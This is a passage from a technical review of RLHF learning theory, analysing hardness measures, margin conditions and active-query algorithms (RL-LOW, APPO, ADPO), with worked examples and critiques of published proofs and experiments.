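For each response other than the best, let γ be the minimum from step 4 when RL-LOW compares that response with the best one. The variance of the estimated difference is roughly proportional to γ/n. The hardness of the problem is

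H = the largest value of γ/Δ² over all prompts and all responses other than the best.

A response is hard to rule out if its estimate is noisy (large γ) or it is nearly as good as the best (small Δ). With two responses and one prompt, γ is 1 and H is 1/Δ², the same as for the majority vote.

In the three-response example, half the comparisons pair the first response with the second, and half pair the second with the third. If the feature differences are linearly independent, there is only one way to write each difference, and all the weights are 1.

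| Response | Gap Δ | γ | γ/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.5 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 2/0.25 = 8 |
| Third | 1 | 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4 | 4/1 = 4 |

H is therefore 8. The third response's estimate is noisier because it combines two sets of log-odds, but its larger gap more than offsets the noise. With the single feature, γ for the second response falls to 1 and both ratios equal 4. H is then 4, so sharing information between pairs halves the number of comparisons needed.

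In larger problems, a rough value for H is d/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, because γ averages exactly d over the labelled comparisons in the dataset if they vary in all d directions. This fits the earlier account of errors and gaps, since √(d/n), the typical error for linear rewards, is smaller than Δ exactly when n exceeds d/Δ².

Measures like H come from the study of bandits, in which a learner tries options with noisy rewards and has to identify the best one within T trials. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) defines H as the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior options. Researchers had generally believed that some strategy could keep the probability of error below exp(−T/H). Carpentier and Locatelli showed why a plausible measure of hardness needs a lower bound to confirm it: they disproved this belief by proving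 that, with K options, every strategy has an error probability of at least exp(−T/(H log K)) on some problem.

Linear structure reduces hardness in bandits too. *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Yang and Tan, 2021) gives a hardness measure that depends only on the gaps of the best d options, however many others there are.

### Matching upper and lower bounds

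Chen and Tan prove that, for all sufficiently large n, the expected regret of RL-LOW is at most

exp(−n/(C·H)),

where C depends only on L. The proof follows the argument about errors and gaps, with one complication. The logarithm in step 3 isn't linear, so the log-odds are slightly wrong on average even though the success rate is right on average. This bias shrinks at the rate 1/√n. Once it is below half the gap for every response, a mistake requires a random error of at least the other half, and the probability of that falls exponentially.

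For any problem in which the largest ratio γ/Δ² is at least four times every other, Chen and Tan construct a second problem that differs only in θ and has a hardness between H and 8H. Their lower bound states that, for any method and large enough n, the expected regrets on the two problems sum to at least exp(−n/(C′·H)), where C′ is another constant that depends on L.

To construct the second problem, they change θ so that the hardest response beats the former best by the same gap, while altering the distribution of the labels as little as possible. The divergence between the two distributions is then proportional to n/H. If this is small, the two problems produce similar data, and a method that does well on one must often fail on the other. The fourfold condition is meant to keep the other gaps from changing too much. (The proof as printed appears to need a factor of 16, which would make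 the class smaller without affecting the overall conclusion.)

The three-response example, with ratios of 8 and 4, falls outside this class, although the upper bound still applies to it. The class includes problems of every hardness, so no method can improve on the dependence on H in general. For example, no method can achieve exp(−n/H^0.9), up to a constant in the exponent, on every problem that meets the span condition.

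### How large n has to be

The bounds depend on n and H in the same way, but their constants differ greatly. For L = 1, the constant C from the proof of the upper bound is in the millions, while C′ is below 1. By comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gives a C between 8 and 10 for a majority vote when the gap is 1 or less.

The condition that n be "sufficiently large" has a similar problem. To make the bias small enough, the proof requires n to exceed a threshold proportional to (1 + e^(2L))⁸. In the three-response example with L = 1, the threshold is about 7 billion comparisons. Shifting the rewards to 0.5, 0 and −0.5 leaves every preference unchanged but allows L = 0.5, which lowers the threshold to about 10 million. A normal approximation suggests that about 325 comparisons would reduce the chance of choosing the second response to 0.1%. The thresholds are so high because of the proof's method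 and don't describe how the algorithm behaves.

For smaller n, only Chen and Tan's 1/√n bound for RL-LOW applies. It also contains large powers of 1 + e^(2L), and in the same example with L = 1 it exceeds the largest possible regret until n is nearly 20 billion.

Even with a realistic constant, a reward model with many features may need a lot of data before the exponential rate begins to help. Suppose d is 4,096, as in the earlier calculation for a seven-billion-parameter model, H is d/Δ², and C is 8. Reducing the chance of preferring a given wrong response to 0.1% would then take about 900,000 comparisons if the smallest gap, Δ, is 0.5 and about 23 million if it is 0.1.

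### Simulations and privacy

In an appendix, Chen and Tan compare RL-LOW with the pessimistic method on synthetic data with two prompts, ten responses per prompt, five features, and an equal number of comparisons for every pair. Over 200 runs at each sample size, RL-LOW had higher regret than the pessimistic method on small samples and lower regret once n was above about 150.

This is encouraging for RL-LOW but weak evidence of an exponential rate. The features are constructed so that the second-best response to each prompt is only 0.05 worse than the best. With d = 5, H is about 2,000 by the rule of thumb, so a few hundred comparisons are too few for the exponential bound to be informative. The advantage at these sample sizes must have some other cause, such as the size of the pessimistic method's penalty.

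Chen and Tan also adapt RL-LOW to protect labellers' privacy by adding random noise to each pair's success rate before step 2. If a pair has m comparisons, one labeller can change its success rate by only 1/m, so noise of order 1/m is enough to hide any individual's choice. The sampling error is of order 1/√m, so when m is large the privacy noise is negligible by comparison, and H remains the right measure of hardness.

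Protecting privacy reduces accuracy less here than under randomised response because Chen and Tan assume that the developer sees the true labels and only has to prevent the output from revealing them.

### Margins with less coverage

A margin also speeds up learning in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data contain rewards instead of comparisons. How much it helps depends on coverage. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cui and Du, 2022) shows that when the data cover an optimal policy, reducing regret to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples without a margin and 1/ε with one. If every situation that the optimal policy can reach also appears in the data with at least some fixed frequency, the number of samples needed to find an optimal policy doesn't depend on ε.

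Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues (2022) obtain a similar result with features in *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Assuming a positive minimum gap but only partial coverage, they prove a rate of (log n)/n, where n is the amount of data. This is clearly faster than 1/√n but much slower than an exponential rate.

### Exponential rates without linear rewards

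The argument about errors and gaps doesn't use features, so linearity may not be essential. Kang (2026) proves an exponential bound for general classes of reward functions in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. The developer fits a reward function from the class by maximum likelihood, using responses sampled from a reference model, and then picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

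The theorem needs three assumptions. The true reward function must belong to the class. The class must be compact, so finitely many of its members can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. Every function in the class, not just the true one, must have a gap of at least Δ on every prompt.

The proof applies the earlier argument to whole reward functions. Under these assumptions, any function that leads to wrong choices must have an expected training loss that exceeds the true function's by at least some fixed amount g. Maximum likelihood selects such a function only if random variation in the labels hides this difference, and Hoeffding's inequality makes that exponentially unlikely. The resulting bound has the form

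expected regret ≤ 2·M·N·exp(−cn),

where M is the largest possible loss from a wrong choice, N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class, and c is proportional to g². Unlike Chen and Tan's bound, it holds for every n. But compactness guarantees only that g is positive, without giving a formula for it, so the theorem has no counterpart to H and doesn't show how the rate depends on the gap.

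The margin assumption is also much stronger than Chen and Tan's, which concerns only the true rewards. Suppose two functions in the class favour different responses to the same prompt, and one can be changed gradually into the other without leaving the class. At some point the best response has to change, and the gap there is zero, which violates the assumption. In a connected class, such as all the weight vectors in a box, the assumption can therefore hold only if every function agrees on the best responses, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem is useful for classes made of separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidate reward functions, but reward models with continuously adjustable weights don't usually form such classes.

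Kang defends the margin by arguing that people can't reliably distinguish responses with almost equal rewards. That is a reason not to care which of two such responses a system picks, but the assumption requires that no such pairs exist, and the argument doesn't show this.

The exponential rate also applies only when the developer picks the top-ranked response. The KL-regularised objective produces a policy that spreads probability over many responses according to their rewards, so even reward errors smaller than the gap change the policy. Kang contrasts the exponential bound with earlier bounds for this objective, which shrink at the rate 1/n. A margin is therefore more relevant to a developer who uses a reward model to select outputs than to one who uses it to train a language model.

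To illustrate the theorem, Kang simulated a linear problem with six responses, 25 unknown weights and 20,000 possible prompts. Over 200 runs with between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, exponential decay fitted the average regret better than decay at the rate 1/n. It explained 88% of the variation in log regret, compared with 66% for 1/n. These were the only two curves tested, so the result doesn't rule out decay at a faster polynomial rate. Kang also acknowledges that the class of functions being fitted violates the margin assumption, because it includes a function that scores all responses equally.

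The true rewards had a uniform margin only because Kang searched for a problem that had one. The program generated random problems until the reward gap between the two best responses was at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The first 46 problems failed, and the 47th had a smallest gap of 0.27, although its average gap was 1.9.

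## Margins that hold for most prompts, without linear rewards

A uniform margin fails if even one prompt has two almost equally good responses, which is why Kang had to search for a problem with a uniform margin. Near-ties are hard to avoid when rewards change continuously with the prompt. There must be a tie somewhere between a prompt where one response is best and a prompt where another is best, so a uniform margin requires that prompts never occur close to that tie.

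The soft margin condition permits near-ties as long as they are rare. It says that, for every t > 0,

share of prompts whose smallest gap is at most t ≤ c·t^k,

where c and k are positive constants. If c = 1 and k = 1, at most 10% of prompts have a gap below 0.1 and at most 1% have a gap below 0.01. With k = 4, those shares fall to 0.01% and 0.000001%. A uniform margin of Δ satisfies the condition for every k, with c = Δ^(−k).

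### Origins in classification

The condition comes from Mammen and Tsybakov's (1999) paper on classification, *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*. They study how to decide which of two populations an observation came from. The best rule picks the population with the higher probability density at that point. They assume that the region where the two densities differ by at most t has size at most c·t^k when t is small. The exponent k is 1 if the difference between the densities crosses zero at a steady slope, and smaller if it flattens out as it crosses. They prove that the excess error over the best rule can then fall faster than 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, obtained rates approaching 1/n.

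Choosing between two responses is a problem of this kind. The prompt is the observation, the label is the response that won, and labellers split almost evenly when the two rewards are nearly tied. Mammen and Tsybakov found that fast rates could not be guaranteed for plug-in rules, which first estimate the probability of each label and then choose the likelier one. A developer who estimates rewards and picks the response with the highest estimate is using a plug-in rule, so this finding seems to count against reward models.

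The difficulty came from the assumptions of Mammen and Tsybakov, who required a smooth boundary between the two regions but not smooth densities. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, assumed instead that the probability of each label varies smoothly. They proved that plug-in rules can then achieve fast rates, in special cases faster than 1/n, and exponential rates under a uniform margin.

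### From winning probabilities to reward gaps

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) brought the soft margin to preference data, stating it in terms of labellers' choices. For each response other than the best, the share of prompts on which the best response beats it with probability at most 1/2 + t must not exceed c·t^(α/(1−α)). The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and α/(1−α) plays the role of k, so α = 0.5 corresponds to k = 1 and α = 0.8 to k = 4. Setting α = 0 imposes no restriction.

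They prefer this form because winning probabilities can be estimated from comparisons, whereas nobody observes rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this condition is at least as strong as one on rewards. A reward gap of t gives the better response a winning probability of at most 1/2 + t/4, so a prompt with a small gap also has a nearly even split. Luo and colleagues use this bound to show that the same exponent applies to reward gaps, with c multiplied by (1/4)^(α/(1−α)).

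When there are more than two responses, the constant c must be multiplied by the number of rivals to the best response. The proof compares the best response with one rival at a time, but the result concerns the closest rival on each prompt. If each of ten rivals nearly ties with the best response on a different tenth of the prompts, then every prompt has a near-tie, even though each rival comes close on only 10% of them. The extra factor is small for a short list of responses, but it can be astronomically large for the responses a language model can produce.

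### A bound on regret that improves with the margin

The main theorem converts an error in estimated rewards into a bound on regret. Let E be the squared reward error, which Luo and colleagues define by summing the squared errors over all responses to a prompt and averaging over prompts. Then

regret ≤ constant × E^(1/(3−2α)).

Without the margin condition, they prove the same bound with exponent 1/3. If E is 0.001, the bound is proportional to 0.1 at α = 0, 0.032 at α = 0.5 and 0.001 as α approaches 1. The theorem holds for estimates obtained by any method, including linear models and neural networks.

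But 1/3 is a suspiciously small exponent for the case without a margin. A short calculation gives 1/2.

For a given prompt, let L be the regret, which is the gap of the chosen response. Let D be the error in the estimated difference in reward between that response and the best one. The developer chose wrongly only because the estimates ranked the chosen response at least as high, so D is at least L. Since D combines the errors on just two responses, D² is at most twice the sum of the squared errors over all responses. Its average over prompts is therefore at most 2E, and

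average of L ≤ average of D ≤ √(average of D²) ≤ √(2E).

With E = 0.001, regret is at most 0.045, including the constant. For two responses with rewards of at most 2, Luo and colleagues' margin-free bound is 0.16 with the constant they give.

The soft margin improves on the square root. We pick a threshold t and divide the prompts where the developer chooses wrongly into two groups.

1. On some prompts, L is at most t. These prompts have a gap of at most t, so they make up a share of at most c·t^k. Each loses at most t, and together they add at most c·t^(k+1) to the average regret.
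2. On the others, L is greater than t. Then D is greater than t as well, so L ≤ D ≤ D²/t. Together these prompts add at most 2E/t.

Adding the two gives

regret ≤ c·t^(k+1) + 2E/t.

Raising t increases the first term and reduces the second. The two terms are equal when t^(k+2) = 2E/c, and the bound is then a constant times E^((k+1)/(k+2)). Substituting k = α/(1−α) makes the exponent 1/(2−α).

| α | k | Published exponent | Bound scales as | Derived exponent | Bound scales as |
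|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.0072 | 0.83 | 0.0032 |
| approaching 1 | unlimited | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

(All the scaled values are for E = 0.001 and leave out constants.)

The published proof also splits the prompts at a threshold, but it counts every mistake on a large-gap prompt as losing the largest possible reward. This replaces the term 2E/t with one proportional to E/t², which is much larger when t is small.

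Comparison with the published baseline therefore overstates how much a strong margin helps. As α approaches 1, the bound improves a hundredfold on that baseline but only about 32-fold on the square-root bound. For α up to 0.5, the published margin bound has an exponent no better than the one available without a margin. Only the sharper calculation shows that the margin helps in that range.

The exponent 1/(2−α) was already known in classification, where Audibert and Tsybakov, whom Luo and colleagues cite, prove the equivalent inequality. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies classes of decision rules with finite VC dimension d, a measure of complexity, and proves that the best possible worst-case excess error is of order (d/n)^(1/(2−α)). This closes a logarithmic gap that had been open for twenty years. The calculation above gives the same expression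 for linear rewards with good coverage, because E is then of order d/n.

### What the average error leaves out

No argument that uses only E can improve on this exponent. Suppose a share t^k of prompts have gaps of about t, and the reward model errs only on those prompts, by just enough to reverse the ranking. The squared error is then about t^(k+2) and the regret about t^(k+1), which matches the bound.

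Real estimates need not concentrate their errors so unfavorably. Audibert and Tsybakov point out that, under a margin condition, the inequality based on average squared error gives slower rates than plug-in rules can achieve. If the error on every response to every prompt is at most e, a mistake is possible only where the gap is at most 2e, and it loses at most 2e in reward. Regret is then at most c·(2e)^(k+1). For k = 1 and e² = 0.001, this bound is 0.001, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 from the squared-error inequality.

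With linear rewards and data that cover every direction in feature space, e shrinks at the rate 1/√n. The soft margin therefore gives regret of order n^(−(k+1)/2), which is 1/n when k = 1. The rate in the theorem by Luo and colleagues doesn't become exponential as α approaches 1 because it depends on the average squared error, which shrinks polynomially even when errors large enough to change a choice are exponentially rare.

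### How strong the margin can be when rewards are smooth

Smooth rewards limit how large k can be. If the difference in reward between two responses changes smoothly with the prompt and crosses zero somewhere, the gap near the crossing grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. If prompts are reasonably common there, the share with a gap below t is at least of order t, so k can't exceed 1.

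Audibert and Tsybakov prove a version of this for prompts whose density stays above a positive constant throughout the region where they occur. A larger k requires either that prompts become scarce near the crossing or that one response be at least as good as the other throughout the interior of the region.

In Luo and colleagues' notation, k ≤ 1 means α ≤ 0.5. In this range, their published theorem gives no faster rate than the margin-free bound, which doesn't need the theorem's main assumption. The range includes the ordinary case of smooth rewards and preferences that switch somewhere among common prompts. In that case, the derived exponent still gives a modest gain, from 1/2 to 2/3.

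### Deep networks and the cost of dimensions

Luo and colleagues apply the theorem to neural network reward models, without assuming a known feature map or linearity. They assume only that each response's reward is a smooth function of d input numbers. The smoothness β is roughly the number of derivatives the function has. A developer fits a fully connected network to N comparisons by maximum likelihood.

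The error has two parts. A network of limited size can't reproduce the true reward exactly, and the data don't determine its parameters exactly. A larger network reduces the first error and increases the second. When they balance, the squared reward error E is at most of order

N^(−β/(d+2β)),

apart from logarithms and a factor that grows as a power of d. Raising this to the power 1/(3−2α) gives the bound on regret.

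The error tends to zero for any sufficiently smooth reward, whereas a linear model can remain wrong even with unlimited data if the true reward isn't linear in the chosen features. But the error shrinks very slowly when d is large, as this table shows for β = 2.

| | d = 10 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent β/(d+2β) | 0.14 | 0.0005 |
| N^(−β/(d+2β)) with 33,000 comparisons | 0.23 | 0.995 |
| Increase in data needed to halve it | 128 times | about 10^617 times |

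With 4,096 inputs, as in the earlier examples, one comparison for each of InstructGPT's training prompts would reduce the bound by only half a percent. Greater smoothness would help, but even an exponent of 0.25 would require β = 2,048, which would make the factor involving d enormous.

Part of this slowness comes from the proof. Known estimators of smooth functions have squared error that shrinks at the rate N^(−2β/(d+2β)), with an exponent twice the one Luo and colleagues obtain. This gap and the loss in converting error to regret together make their margin-free regret exponent a third of the best possible, 0.048 instead of 0.14 when d = 10 and β = 2.

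A better method would not remove the dependence on dimension, however. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that, for two labels and under their density assumption, no method can beat the rate n^(−β(k+1)/(2β+d)) in the worst case, provided kβ is at most d. With β = 2 and k = 1, the exponent is 0.29 for d = 10 and about 0.001 for d = 4,096. A linear model with the same soft margin achieves an exponent of 1 for any d. Smoothness alone is too weak an assumption for thousands of inputs, so a useful guarantee for a large reward model needs more structure. For example, realistic prompts and responses may vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions, but the theorem doesn't use this.

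The setting also differs from language modelling in that Luo and colleagues assume a fixed, finite list of responses available for every prompt. They require the data to cover this list well, and they measure coverage with a graph that links each compared pair of responses, weighted by the pair's share of the data. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix must stay above a positive constant. It falls towards zero if some response is almost cut off from the rest. In their example, labellers compare responses 1 and 2 many times, responses 2 and 3 equally often, and responses 3 and 4 only once. As the number of comparisons N grows, the eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The error bound is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so this outweighs the benefit of the extra data and the bound never approaches zero. The cause is much the same as in the example by Zhu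 and colleagues, where maximum likelihood went wrong because of a single informative label.

Even with ideal coverage, this eigenvalue is at most 2/(K − 1) for K responses. The bound on E is proportional to √K divided by the eigenvalue, so it grows at least as fast as K^1.5 when K is large. This growth is manageable for a system that chooses among five options, but not for one that writes free text.

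### Experiments on network shape and label quality

Luo and colleagues ran simulations with two responses and prompts drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional cube. The reward of the first response was a sine wave applied to a weighted sum of transformed inputs, with values between −2 and 2, and the second response had the opposite reward. Each training set had 16,384 comparisons, with another 8,192 for evaluation and 16,384 for testing.

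The first experiment varied the network's width from 4 to 4,096 and its depth from 3 to 13, repeating each configuration 50 times. Regret fell as the networks grew, then rose once they became too large. A wide range of widths and depths came close to the minimum regret, so a developer wouldn't need to know how smooth the reward is to choose a reasonable network.

This supports the account of two competing errors, but not the theorem's formulas for network size. For d = 10, β = 2 and 16,384 comparisons, those formulas give a network about a million units wide and 48,384 layers deep. The networks that worked well in the simulations were a tiny fraction of that size.

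The second experiment fixed the network at width 64 and depth 4 and varied label quality. Luo and colleagues replaced the true winning probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 in between 10% and 80% of the training and evaluation comparisons, and left the test set clean. Regret was higher and more variable when more labels were ambiguous. The pattern was the same under the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstone model, which replaces σ with the normal distribution function, and for two other nonlinear reward functions. Luo and colleagues take this as support for curating data carefully and perhaps for filtering out ambiguous comparisons.

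The result is plausible, but it doesn't test the margin theorem. A winning probability drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6 averages one half, so each altered label is equally likely to favor either response. Altering 80% of the labels therefore cuts the better response's average advantage over an even split to a fifth of its original size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote would then need 25 times as many labels for the same guarantee, regardless of how the gaps are distributed.

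The alteration also leaves α unchanged. Shrinking every advantage by the same factor increases the constant c but not the exponent k, and the true rewards in the test set stay the same. With the sine reward, roughly 1.6% of prompts have a gap below 0.1 and 16% have a gap below 1, which corresponds to k = 1 at every noise level. Both experiments kept the number of comparisons fixed. A direct test would change how often small gaps occur and then measure how quickly regret falls as the number of comparisons grows.

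## Using both assumptions to ask people fewer questions

The guarantees for learning from comparisons so far are for offline RLHF. In online RLHF, developers can use the existing labels to choose what to ask next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025) assumes both linear rewards and a positive gap. It proves that a system can then respond to an endless stream of prompts while asking people a finite number of questions.

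### The setting

Ji and colleagues treat the problem as a contextual duelling bandit. "Contextual" means that the reward of each option depends on the prompt, and "duelling" means that feedback compares two options instead of scoring one. In each round, the system receives a random prompt, picks two responses, and decides whether to ask a person which is better. The reward is linear in known features and lies between 0 and 1.

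Two totals measure the system's performance over T rounds: the number of questions it asks and its cumulative regret, which is the reward lost by its first response, summed over all rounds. The second response is only a baseline for comparison, so its quality doesn't count. If cumulative regret stays below a fixed limit however large T becomes, the system eventually stops making mistakes.

Their gap Δ is the smallest positive gap over all prompts and responses. Several responses may therefore tie for best, which Chen and Tan's theorem rules out, but every other response must be worse than the best by at least Δ.

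### The APPO algorithm

Their algorithm is APPO, short for "active proximal policy optimisation". It measures how much the existing labels reveal about a pair of responses. Let z be the difference between the two feature vectors, and let M be λI plus the sum of zzᵀ over all the comparisons labelled so far. The uncertainty of the pair is

u(z) = √(zᵀM⁻¹z).

This is the pessimistic method's coverage term with a sum instead of an average, so it shrinks as labels accumulate. Each round has five steps.

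1. Fit the weights θ̂ to the labelled comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a small penalty on large weights.
2. Draw a baseline response uniformly at random.
3. For every response, estimate its advantage over the baseline, θ̂ · z, and add a bonus b·u(z), capping the total at 1. Choose the response with the highest total.
4. If u(z) for that response is at most a threshold Γ, return it without asking anyone, and leave the model unchanged.
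5. Otherwise, draw a replacement for it from the current policy, ask a labeller to compare the replacement with the baseline, and use the answer to update M and the policy. The update raises the probability of responses with high totals.

The constant b is large enough that, with high probability, the bonus exceeds the error in every estimate. Step 3 is therefore optimistic. It overstates the value of poorly understood responses, whereas a pessimistic method understates it. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset, where the system can't ask more questions to resolve the uncertainty. When it can, optimism leads it to ask about responses that might be best.

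In the earlier example, A has features (1, 1), B has (1, 0.5) and C has (0, 0). With λ = 1 and Γ = 0.1, 96 comparisons of A with B reduce the pair's uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.1. The rule then requires no more labels for that pair, or for any pair of responses to another prompt that differ only by 0.5 in brevity. A and C also differ in correctness, about which the labels give no information, so their uncertainty is still above 1 and the rule would require a label.

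### Why the questions run out

Linearity limits how often a pair can be uncertain. Each label on a pair with uncertainty u multiplies the determinant of M by exactly 1 + u². If every labelled pair has uncertainty above Γ, N labels multiply the determinant by at least (1 + Γ²)^N, which grows exponentially in N.

But the determinant can't grow that fast. If feature differences have length at most L, each question adds at most L² to the sum of M's diagonal entries. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when M is equally large in all d directions, so N questions multiply it by at most (1 + NL²/(λd))^d. This grows only polynomially in N. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

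N ≤ d · log(1 + NL²/(λd)) / log(1 + Γ²).

Since N appears on the right only inside a logarithm, it is at most of order d/Γ², apart from logarithmic factors. Roughly, there are d directions to learn about, and each takes 1/Γ² questions.

The gap Δ determines how small Γ has to be. Suppose APPO returns a response without asking. The best response's true advantage over the baseline is at most its total in step 3, which is at most the chosen response's total. The chosen response's total is at most its true advantage plus 2b·u(z), so the regret is at most 2bΓ. If 2bΓ is less than Δ, the regret must be zero, because no response has a positive gap below Δ.

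The constant b is of order √d/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in reward (about 0.2 for rewards between 0 and 1). Γ must then be of order κΔ/√d. Treating κ as a constant, as Ji and colleagues do, and substituting into d/Γ² gives

number of questions: of order d²/Δ².

(One lemma prints Γ with d in place of √d, which would make the count d³/Δ². The theorem and the end of the lemma's proof have √d.)

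All the regret comes from rounds with a question, each of which can lose about b·u(z). The determinant argument also limits the sum of u² over these rounds to order d, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of u is at most of order √(Nd). Multiplying by b gives

cumulative regret: of order d²/Δ.

| Change | Bound on questions | Bound on cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gap halved | 4 times as large | 2 times as large |
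| Number of features doubled | 4 times as large | 4 times as large |
| Both | 16 times as large | 8 times as large |

The printed proof has a flaw at step 5. It assumes that every pair shown to a labeller has uncertainty above Γ, but APPO checks this for the response chosen in step 3 and then asks about a replacement. The replacement may be much less informative, and could even be the baseline itself, in which case the answer gives no information. Asking about the response from step 3 instead fixes this. The count then holds, and the regret bound still holds because the chain of inequalities above applies to that response.

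Ji and colleagues compare APPO with AURORA, an earlier algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues that also exploits a gap. With A possible responses, AURORA's regret bound is of order A²d/Δ, and its bound on the number of questions is of order A³d²/Δ². APPO's bounds do not depend on A, which is a substantial improvement for language models, although the two papers define regret slightly differently.

### How many questions that means

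With 4,096 features and a gap of 0.5, d²/Δ² is 67 million. The rule of thumb for offline data, d/Δ², is smaller by a factor of d. The extra factor arises because b has to cover errors in every direction at once.

The constants make matters worse. Suppose there are only ten features, the gap is 0.5, feature vectors and weights have length at most 1, κ is 0.2 and the guarantee may fail 5% of the time. Then d²/Δ² is 400, but the proof's formula sets Γ to about 0.00004 and bounds the number of questions at about a trillion. Γ is a setting of APPO, so its value affects how the algorithm runs, whereas the large constants in Chen and Tan's bounds don't affect how RL-LOW runs. A developer who followed the formula would ask more than 500 million questions about pairs that differ by one unit in a single feature. In practice, the developer would have to choose a much larger Γ and lose the proof's guarantee.

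Setting Γ also requires knowing Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search when Δ is unknown. If the developer assumes a gap Δ of 0.5 when the true gap is 0.1, APPO may stop asking questions while it still picks responses up to 0.5 worse than the best. It would then repeat those mistakes indefinitely, because it learns nothing from rounds without a question.

### What remains without the gap

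Ji and colleagues call the gap assumption mild. Like Kang, they argue that people have difficulty telling nearly equal responses apart, and conclude that one can roughly treat all the nearly best responses as optimal. They add that the smallest reward difference in UltraFeedback, a dataset they use, is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Treating near-ties as ties doesn't create a gap between optimal and suboptimal responses. Suppose the responses to a prompt are worse than the best by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. Wherever one draws the line, the first response beyond it is only 0.01 worse than the last one inside.

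The proof does support a weaker claim that fits the paper's argument better. If Γ is set so that 2bΓ is less than a chosen tolerance ε, every step of the derivation still holds except the last, and the loss from a response that APPO returns without asking is less than ε instead of zero. The number of questions is of order d²/ε², with no assumption about gaps. Someone who doesn't care about losses below ε can therefore drop the margin assumption and still ask only a finite number of questions. However, cumulative regret may then grow by up to ε per prompt, whereas it would stay constant with a true gap.

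### From APPO to ADPO

As written, APPO can't run on free text, because step 3 searches every possible response and a baseline drawn uniformly from all strings would be gibberish. For language models, Ji and colleagues therefore propose ADPO (active direct preference optimisation), which builds on DPO.

In DPO, the language model's own probabilities imply a reward. The implied difference in reward between two responses is a constant times the difference in how much training has raised their log-probabilities. ADPO goes through a dataset of response pairs in batches and computes this difference for each pair. If its size is at most a threshold, ADPO requests the label. If it is larger, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. With a threshold of 1.3, used in one of its main experiments, the model labels a pair itself whenever it gives one response more than a 79% chance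 of winning.

ADPO also asks for labels selectively, but it drops the assumptions behind the theorem. Ji and colleagues note that real rewards need not be linear. ADPO has no fixed feature map, so it has no matrix M and no u(z). Its threshold comes from a grid search, not from Δ. It also trains on pairs that nobody labelled, whereas APPO leaves its model unchanged in rounds without a question. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of APPO doesn't apply to ADPO, and they leave a theory of ADPO to future work.

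The two rules can disagree sharply, because u(z) measures how much evidence there is about a pair, while ADPO measures how large the predicted difference is. After a million comparisons of two equally good responses, APPO would stop requesting labels for them, but ADPO would continue. The disagreement is more dangerous when the predicted difference is large but there is little evidence for it. In the four-response example by Zhu and colleagues, a single misleading label gave response 2 an estimated reward of 1.36 and response 3 a reward of 0. With a threshold of 1.3, ADPO would accept this wrong ranking and train on it, whereas APPO, with a reasonably small Γ, would request another label.

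### Experiments with ADPO

Ji and colleagues trained two models, each with about seven billion parameters. Zephyr-Beta, which derives from Mistral-7B, was trained on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and Zephyr-Gemma, which derives from Gemma-7B, on 6,751 pairs from a smaller dataset. The datasets already contained labels, so asking a question meant revealing a stored label.

They tested the models on ARC and HellaSwag, which test commonsense reasoning, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They also used MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 models judge the quality of the answers. MT-Bench gives scores, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate against a reference model. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for answer length.

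| Model and method | Labels | Average of ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag | TruthfulQA alone | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta before training | 0 | 59.79 | 40.36 | 6.39 | 4.59 |
| Zephyr-Beta with DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 | 45.15 | 7.41 | 13.57 |
| Zephyr-Beta with ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 52.25 | 7.20 | 12.67 |
| Zephyr-Gemma before training | 0 | 61.13 | 46.92 | 5.59 | 0.13 |
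| Zephyr-Gemma with DPO | 6,751 | 64.67 | 52.07 | 5.72 | 3.68 |
| Zephyr-Gemma with ADPO | 3,652 | 67.24 | 57.55 | 6.51 | 3.81 |

ADPO used about a quarter of the labels in the first case and just over half in the second. In both cases it averaged about three points higher than DPO on the three tests, and more than 70% of that gain came from TruthfulQA. On the two benchmarks that GPT-4 judged, ADPO did slightly worse than DPO with Zephyr-Beta and better with Zephyr-Gemma.

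Most of the improvement in scores came from the pseudo-labels. When Ji and colleagues discarded the confident pairs instead of labelling them automatically, which is closer to APPO, Zephyr-Beta averaged 62.90 with 34,000 labels, compared with 62.80 for DPO with all the labels. Selective asking alone therefore only matched DPO, though with 55% of the labels.

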